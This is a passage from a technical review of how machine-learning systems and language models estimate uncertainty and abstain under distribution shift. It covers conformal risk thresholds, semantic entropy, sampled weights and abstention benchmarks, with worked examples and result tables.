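*ShiftGuard* reports no tests under shift. It uses one network and ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and states that its guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution.

Bai and Jin tested weighting on drug discovery, where the system selects promising compounds and the loss is the cost of pursuing an inactive one. The losses stayed close to or below their targets even with estimated weights. But the shift was artificial and mild, because they created it by resampling compounds by molecular weight, using a formula that keeps no compound with more than twice the probability of any other. The importance-weighted sample size therefore cannot fall below 89% of the number of calibration points, whereas it fell to 6% in the example with two cameras.

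Saeed and colleagues ran the most demanding test. They set thresholds for a target risk of 10% using labelled data from four familiar tasks and two practice shifts, then applied them to nine shifted test sets, none of which was recorded from a system in use. Three came from other real datasets: messages from bank customers, financial news on Twitter, and exam questions. The other six were constructed, for example by changing the proportions of the labels or the wording of the options.

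The learned score in the table is a small model that predicts errors from the entropy, the top probability, its margin over the runner-up and the number of options. The full system adds further signals, including whether the probabilities change when the options appear in a different order. It also sends unfamiliar inputs to a more cautious threshold. With three training runs per model, there were 27 tests:

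| Method | Tests above 10% risk, smaller model | Average coverage, smaller model | Tests above 10% risk, larger model | Average coverage, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 15 | 43% | 5 | 56% |
| Learned score | 5 | 38% | 3 | 56% |
| Full system | 4 | 33% | 6 | 60% |
| Full system's score with the stricter of two thresholds for every input | 3 | 33% | 2 | 53% |

If the original guarantee still applied, the true risk would exceed 10% in at most about three tests on average. The learned score came close to that number, but no theorem guarantees this here. The authors acknowledge that no guarantee is possible for shifts outside the calibration data. The strictest rule did best, but they found this only after analysing the results and recommend confirming it on new data.

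The number of failed tests can also be misleading, because a system can avoid failing by not answering. The full system exceeded the 5% target in none of the 27 tests on either model, but it answered none of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and only 1.4% with the larger one.

A stricter threshold after an alarm did not always make the answers safer. In simulated streams that switched to exam questions, it reduced the share with error rates above the target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. In streams that contained requests outside the available options, the smaller model's share rose from 20% to 38%, even though its coverage fell from 14% to 5%.

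New labels helped on some tasks. After further training on the shifted tasks, the authors set new thresholds using 160 labelled inputs from each. On the task with requests outside the options, coverage rose from zero to 45% for the smaller model and 67% for the larger one, with error rates of about 4%. On financial news, the larger model answered only 7% of the inputs and got 27% of those wrong. The authors conclude that a certificate based on 160 inputs is fragile.

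### The remaining value of sampled uncertainty

Calibration labels can certify a threshold for any score, but the score determines how many inputs the system can answer. *ShiftGuard* shows this for a target risk of 5%. The ranking column gives the AUC between right and wrong answers:

| Score in *ShiftGuard* | Ranking of errors | Coverage with 250 calibration images | Coverage with 1,000 calibration images |
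|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.923 | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Entropy, top probability and distance from familiar images | 0.881 | None certified | 80.6% |
| Distance alone | 0.822 | None certified | 62.0% |

A better ranking matters most when labels are scarce. At the same coverage, a poor ranking lets through more errors, which raises the bound on the error rate, and a small sample raises it further. After a strong covariate shift, 1,000 labels can have an effective sample size of only 61, so a better score from a deep ensemble could help most there. None of these studies tested a deep ensemble in that setting.

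Sampling does not always improve the ranking. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared a single network's softmax confidence with the variance across dropout passes. The two performed almost identically on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with softmax confidence and more than 20% with dropout variance. This agrees with later evidence that the averaged prediction is usually a better basis for abstention than disagreement between draws.

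A single threshold can also fail across different kinds of input even when the score ranks errors well within each kind. In the tests by Saeed and colleagues, the top probability and the learned score ranked errors almost equally well on the shifted data. Yet with the smaller model, the error rate exceeded the target in 15 tests using the top probability and in five using the learned score. They suggest that the same top probability means different things when a model chooses among four options and among 77. Averaging over draws might make scores more comparable between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but only if the draws disagree more where errors are more common. When Saeed and colleagues added a measure of unfamiliarity, distance from familiar text, to the risk score, the total number of failed tests over three target levels rose from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for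 the larger one.

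## Language models that sample answers instead of weights

People who use a language model through a company's service usually can't change its weights, but they can ask it the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. All the answers come from the same weights.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Suppose a user asks a language model ten times what year a museum opened. Seven answers give 1912, two give 1921 and one gives 1902. The simplest confidence score is the fraction of answers that match the most common one, here 0.7.

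Counting is harder when answers are whole sentences, because "It opened in 1912" and "The opening year was 1912" have different words but the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure uncertainty over meanings. A second model judges whether one answer implies another, and answers that imply each other go into the same group. If group $g$ contains $n_g$ of the $n$ answers, the semantic entropy is

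$$H = -\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\log_2\frac{n_g}{n}$$

For groups of 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is $0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33$, or about 1.16 bits. Without the grouping, ten differently worded sentences would give 3.32 bits even if they all named the same year.

| Sizes of the groups | Share of the largest group | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 1.16 |
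| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 1.36 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.4 | 1.57 |

The two scores can disagree because entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. It depends on the grouping too. If the second model wrongly split the seven answers into groups of 4 and 3, the entropy would rise from 1.16 to 1.85 bits.

Ten answers give only a rough estimate of how often the model produces a given meaning. If 7 of the 10 share a meaning, a 95% confidence interval for that meaning's long-run share runs from about 35% to 93%. A meaning that the model produces 5% of the time is missing from ten answers about 60% of the time, which is one reason entropy estimates from small samples tend to be too low.

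According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than confidence scores based on word probabilities, and withholding high-entropy answers raised accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues present semantic entropy as a way to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers and only some of a model's false statements. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulations as answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that may contradict each other when the user repeats the question. If a model gives the same false answer every time, the semantic entropy is zero.

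High semantic entropy doesn't always indicate an error. If a user asks for the name of any French river, ten sampled answers may name five different rivers, all correctly. With only one set of weights, semantic entropy cannot distinguish a question with many right answers from one that the model has too little information to answer.

### Diagnostics for independent answers

If the model generates each answer afresh, the answers to one prompt are independent draws. To compute R-hat and effective sample size (ESS), the user needs a number for each answer, such as 1 if it belongs to the most common group and 0 otherwise. Suppose the user collects 400 answers to each of three questions and splits each set into four groups of 100:

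| | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of the most common meaning | 98% | 70% | 98% |
| Is that meaning true? | Yes | Yes | No |
| ESS | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| R-hat | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Standard error of the share | 0.7 points | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |

As with dropout passes, R-hat is near 1 by construction, though it would be undefined if all 400 answers had the same meaning, because there would be no variation within the groups. The diagnostics are equally good for A and C. Good diagnostics mean only that the user has measured the model's answer distribution precisely.

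If each answer is sampled independently, a user could apply the stopping rules of Denoodt and Hess, which require independent draws, and keep sampling until an answer's share was clearly above or below a threshold. This would not work if all the answers came from one conversation, because the earlier answers would be part of the model's input and it might repeat them.

Sampling more answers cannot remove errors that the model repeats. Suppose a system answers when at least seven of ten sampled answers agree, and it receives 1,000 questions of three kinds. On the first kind, the model gives the right answer 95% of the time. On the second, it gives five wrong answers equally often. On the third, it gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time.

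| | Before a shift | After a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a consistent right answer | 700 | 500 |
| Questions with scattered false answers | 200 | 200 |
| Questions with a consistent false answer | 100 | 300 |
| Coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Selective risk | 13% | 38% |

The rule catches nearly all the scattered errors, and before the shift it cuts the error rate from 30% to 13%. After the shift, coverage stays the same while selective risk triples, and a user could not detect the increase from the amount of agreement or the number of abstentions.

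Agreement between sampled answers also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. If two possible answers differ in one word and have probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, the probability of the more likely answer rises to 84% at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives that answer. A threshold on agreement therefore applies only at the temperature for which the user chose it.

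### Sampling the weights of a language model

Someone with access to a model's weights can sample those instead of its answers. In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) did this with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. They sampled only the 218 million weights of its last attention layer and left the others fixed.

Their software treats ordinary training and sampling as versions of one procedure. In the simplest form, each step changes the weights by

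$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \frac{\epsilon}{n}\,\nabla\log p(w_k \mid D) + \sqrt{2\epsilon T}\;\zeta_k$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\epsilon$ the step size and $\zeta_k$ random Gaussian noise. With $T = 0$, the noise disappears and the procedure is ordinary training. With $T = 1/n$ and small enough steps, the chain samples from the posterior in the long run. Running several chains from different random seeds and keeping the last weights of each therefore turns a deep ensemble into a Bayesian one. Since the noise shrinks as the training set grows, Duffield and colleagues consider that ordinary ensembles already approximate the posterior in some sense.

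For Llama 3 they used a version with momentum and ran ten chains on a set of science textbooks. Training took about 16 hours on one data-centre GPU. They then removed the last word from 100 scientific statements, asked the models to predict it, and repeated the test with the statements translated into Samoan. The detection column below gives the share of random pairs in which the Samoan statement had the higher uncertainty. Loss is the average negative log probability of the right word, so lower is better:

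| Model | Uncertainty score | Detection of Samoan | Loss, English | Loss, Samoan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without further training | Predictive entropy | 0.62 | 4.68 | 11.41 |
| One trained network | Predictive entropy | 0.80 | 4.20 | 9.87 |
| One chain | Predictive entropy | 0.85 | 4.28 | 9.98 |
| One chain | Mutual information | 0.17 | 4.28 | 9.98 |
| Ten chains | Predictive entropy | 0.90 | 4.40 | 9.83 |
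| Ten chains | Mutual information | 0.95 | 4.40 | 9.83 |

Predictive entropy alone gave about two thirds of the improvement from 0.80 to 0.95, and using the disagreement between chains gave the rest. Disagreement was the better score here, but it ranked errors worst in the thyroid study. That study tested the scores on wrong answers, whereas this experiment measured whether they rose on foreign text, and a simple language detector could also recognise Samoan.

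The higher loss on English means the typical probability assigned to the right word fell from 1.5% to 1.2%. The single network's loss had a standard deviation of 0.14 between training runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. Averaging predictions cannot give a higher loss than the average of the networks' individual losses, so the ten sampled networks must have had an average loss of at least 4.40.

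The single chain scored 0.17, far worse than chance. In 83% of pairs, its sampled networks disagreed less about the Samoan statement than about the English one. Duffield and colleagues suspect that the chain stayed in one mode and collected nearly identical weights, so the networks agreed and their agreement looked like certainty. A user who trusted that agreement would have treated the Samoan text as the safer input.

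R-hat across several chains could expose this kind of failure. But Duffield and colleagues report neither R-hat nor ESS for the Llama 3 experiments, and the ten-chain version kept only one draw per chain, too few to compute R-hat. They note that users could save more draws. They call convergence diagnostics a key part of work with MCMC but left them out of their library because another package, Pyro, supplies them. They did check their samplers on a model with eight parameters, where the results broadly matched those of the No-U-Turn Sampler.

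Sampling only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users train while the original model stays fixed, takes less compute. Duffield and colleagues fitted a Laplace approximation to an adapter for Llama 2 with 200,000 weights, but used it to stop the model from forgetting earlier books as it learned new ones. R-hat and ESS cannot check such an approximation. Sommer and Rügamer recommend adapters, with hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of weights, as a realistic scale for sampling research. Llama 3, whose results appear above, is the only language model in their 2026 comparison of sampled networks.

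### Questions without an answer

Some questions have no definite answer even when their subject is familiar. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much of a drug to give their dog, which has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the user hasn't mentioned.

Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack necessary details. The researchers created more of the last kind by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They counted a response as abstention if it said that the answer was unknown, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the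 model abstained. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Making the model larger hardly helped. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights had almost the same average recall.

Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and the reasoning models' abstention recall was 24% lower on average. Recall also fell in mathematics and science, where the extra training had improved accuracy. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or declined. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

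The reasoning text often expressed uncertainty, but the final answer was still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in reasoning models, which failed to abstain even though their internal states indicated whether a problem was solvable. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers during training favours definite ones. In a series of models released after each stage of training, abstention fell after the stage that used such a reward. Instructions that described when to abstain raised it again, without many more needless abstentions.

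AbstentionBench judges individual responses, not agreement between them. Sampling might help with the question about the dog's dose if the model assumed a different weight each time, because the doses would then differ. If it always assumed 10 kg, every answer would be 50 mg and semantic entropy would be zero. A system that samples answers must also check the content of the largest group of answers. If nine of ten responses ask for the dog's weight, the system should ask for it too rather than give the dose from the tenth.

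The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers may have changed how they train for abstention since then. The finding about model size may also apply only to the Llama series.

#### Stopping before the answer is finished

If a model's internal states contain information about likely failure, a system can use it directly. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) apply Chow's rule during the answer instead of once at the end. After each word, they estimate the probability that the final answer will be correct, and they stop the model when this probability falls below the value of abstaining.

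One could estimate the probability of a correct answer by sampling many continuations and checking each, but this takes a lot of computation. Davidov and colleagues instead train a small network on the model's internal states, using earlier solutions labelled right or wrong. Because of these labels, a false answer counts as a failure even if the model always gives it, unlike with semantic entropy.

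On olympiad mathematics problems, with the system abstaining on 90% of them, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy without abstention | Best rival method, 10% coverage | Stopping during the answer, 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 75% | 91% |

The gains are large, but even Phi-3 solved at least 10% of the problems, so with a perfect ranking it could have answered 10% of them without an error. Instead, more than a third of the answers in that 10% were wrong. Both models are small and were no longer recent in 2026.

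### Answers from incomplete evidence

An input can also lose information that the model needs. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* tested this with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model received either up to 18 frames from each video or only six. It generated one answer and a numerical confidence rating at a temperature of 0, so the test did not involve sampled answers.

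Median confidence was 0.9 in both cases. Removing two thirds of the frames lowered average confidence by about 3 percentage points, from 0.832 to 0.804, and raised the error rate by about 4. The paper concludes from the small drop in confidence that confidence doesn't track the available evidence, but accuracy also fell only slightly, which wouldn't justify a much larger drop.

At a fixed threshold of 0.71, the system abstained more often and selective risk hardly changed:

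| Frames | Error rate, all answered | Coverage at the threshold | Selective risk at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 | 23.6% | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

This is what a user would want from abstention, although with only 161 answers, the true risk in the lower row could be from about 5% to 15%. The paper's main example of failure is a question about two dogs, which the model answered wrongly with a confidence of 0.70 after losing most of the frames. The threshold of 0.71 would have withheld that answer.

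Better evidence for the paper's conclusion comes from a second test, which used the probabilities that the model assigned to the five options. Some runs showed six frames from only half of the video, so that events in the other half were missing entirely:

| Frames | Accuracy | Average top probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18, whole video | 82.4% | 87.1% | 4.7 points |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 87.6% | 6.3 points |
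| 6, first half only | 77.3% | 86.1% | 8.8 points |
| 6, second half only | 78.7% | 87.2% | 8.5 points |

Accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points when half the video was missing, but the top probability fell by at most one point. The model therefore became more overconfident, though the change is small for a test of one model on 300 questions. The paper doesn't report selective risk at a fixed threshold for the half videos.

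It suggests that the evidence should set an upper limit on confidence, but leaves the method for later work. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) computes confidence from evidence for scientific claims and medical questions. A language model splits each claim into conditions that must hold. A second model estimates how strongly the available sentences support each condition and how strongly they contradict it, and the difference between these estimates is the condition's margin. If the sentences are irrelevant, the margins stay near zero and the system abstains.

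Abdaljalil and colleagues report that abstaining when confidence was low substantially reduced errors for all six language models they tested, while the choice of model affected accuracy only modestly. They did not test shifted inputs. Their confidence score also has a weakness, because it uses only the largest margin among the critical conditions. If a medical question has two such conditions, one with strong support and one with no evidence, the system answers "yes" with high confidence.

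### Text from a different source

Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, tested abstention on text that differed from the labelled examples. The task was to decide whether a text was positive or negative. The labelled examples were film reviews, and the shifted test set had 4,750 social media posts. The system answered only when its estimated probability was at least 95%, or when an equivalent rule allowed it. These are the results for two language models:

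| Method | Phi-3.5: accuracy of answers | Phi-3.5: coverage | Mixtral: accuracy of answers | Mixtral: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, original output | 78% | 96% | 68% | 99% |
| Temperature scaling, original output | 84% | 79% | 71% | 90% |
| Softmax, new final layers | 85% | 9% | 87% | 10% |
| Conformal sets, new final layers | 68% | 32% | 77% | 32% |
| Bayesian last layer | 94% | 7% | 96% | 12% |
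| Schmaltz's method | 100% | 1% | 95% | 2% |

With the original output, actual accuracy was as low as 68% at a nominal 95%. Training new final layers on the reviews made the system abstain on most posts, but more than one in eight of its softmax answers were still wrong.

The Bayesian last layer is a variational approximation over the weights of the final layer only. Its error rate was 4–6%, compared with 13–15% for softmax with new layers at about the same coverage. This is encouraging evidence that uncertainty about weights can help a language model abstain after a shift, although the two sets of layers also differed in design. Schmaltz's target was 95% accuracy for each label separately, which is stricter than 95% overall. Mixtral with the Bayesian layer missed this target, because only 79% of the posts it labeled negative were negative.

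His own method replaces softmax with a function that also compares the input with the labelled examples. If $z_i$ is the score for label $i$, the estimated probability is

$$\frac{(2+q)^{\,d z_i}}{\sum_c (2+q)^{\,d z_c}}$$

Here $q$ counts how many of the nearest training examples, starting with the closest, have the same predicted label as the input and a correct prediction. The count stops at the first example that fails. $d$ falls from 1 to 0 as the input gets further from the training examples. If the scores for two labels differ by 1 and $q = 8$, the leading label has a probability of 0.91 when $d = 1$ and 0.61 when $d = 0.2$. When $d = 0$, both labels have a probability of 0.5, however large the difference in scores.

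The method came closest to the target, but it answered only 1–2% of the posts. With Phi-3.5 it made no errors in roughly 50 answers, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to 6%. On a second task, checking simple factual statements, it found no reliable threshold for Mixtral at 95% and answered nothing. A system that answers so rarely is safe after this shift, but it leaves nearly all the work to people.

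### Unfamiliar inputs when the training data are undisclosed

The developers of many language models don't disclose the training data, so users can't compare it with the inputs the model receives in use. The previous section corrected for covariate shift with the weights $q(x)/p(x)$, but the denominator is unknown if $p(x)$ is the distribution of the original training text.

Researchers therefore substitute a dataset they do know. In the Llama 3 experiment, Samoan was unfamiliar relative to the science textbooks, whatever the model had seen before. The loss on Samoan suggests that it was also unfamiliar to the original model, because at 11.41 it was only slightly below 11.76, the loss from guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 128,000 word pieces. For Schmaltz's method, an input is unfamiliar if it is far from the labelled examples or if its nearest neighbour among them doesn't support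 the prediction. Social media posts are out of distribution by that standard, although a language model has probably read many of them.

It can also be hard to tell whether a dataset is shifted from the training data. Schmaltz's factual statements look much like the training examples to a person, but classifiers are less accurate on them. He concludes that people can't easily recognise a shift in such data by reading it. A public benchmark, on the other hand, may seem new when its questions were in the model's undisclosed training text, in which case the test partly measures recall.

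Even if the training data were fully disclosed, evaluators would still have to decide which differences from it matter. A model can correctly add two long numbers even if that sum never appeared in training, and it may consistently repeat a popular misconception that appeared thousands of times. The question about the dog is ordinary text with one missing fact. Testing the model on labelled examples from the intended use shows how often it is wrong on them, whatever its training data were.

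### Access to uncertainty in deployed systems

The uncertainty estimate that a deployed system can use depends on how much of the model its operator can reach:

| Access | Possible estimates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Agreement, semantic entropy, stated confidence | Consistent false answers look certain |
| Word probabilities | Top probability, entropy over listed options | They hardly changed when half the video was missing |
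| Internal states | Predicted chance of success, distance from known examples | They require labelled examples |
| Weights | Disagreement between sampled networks | Sampling is expensive, and its convergence is hard to check |

The video study shows that at least one commercial service has supplied word probabilities. Schmaltz notes that commercial services may not reveal their internal states. He suggests passing their answers through an open model and calibrating on that model's internal states, but leaves testing this to later work. For people who run their own models, Davidov and colleagues have released software that stops unpromising answers early, which can save computation. Semantic entropy requires more computation, because sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times the work of sampling one, and the answers must then be compared.

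*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for medical use because it needs no retraining and works with different models. The evidence it cites comes from tests on general questions and longer texts. Such a gate could catch drug doses that change from one answer to the next, but not a wrong dose that the model repeats in every answer.
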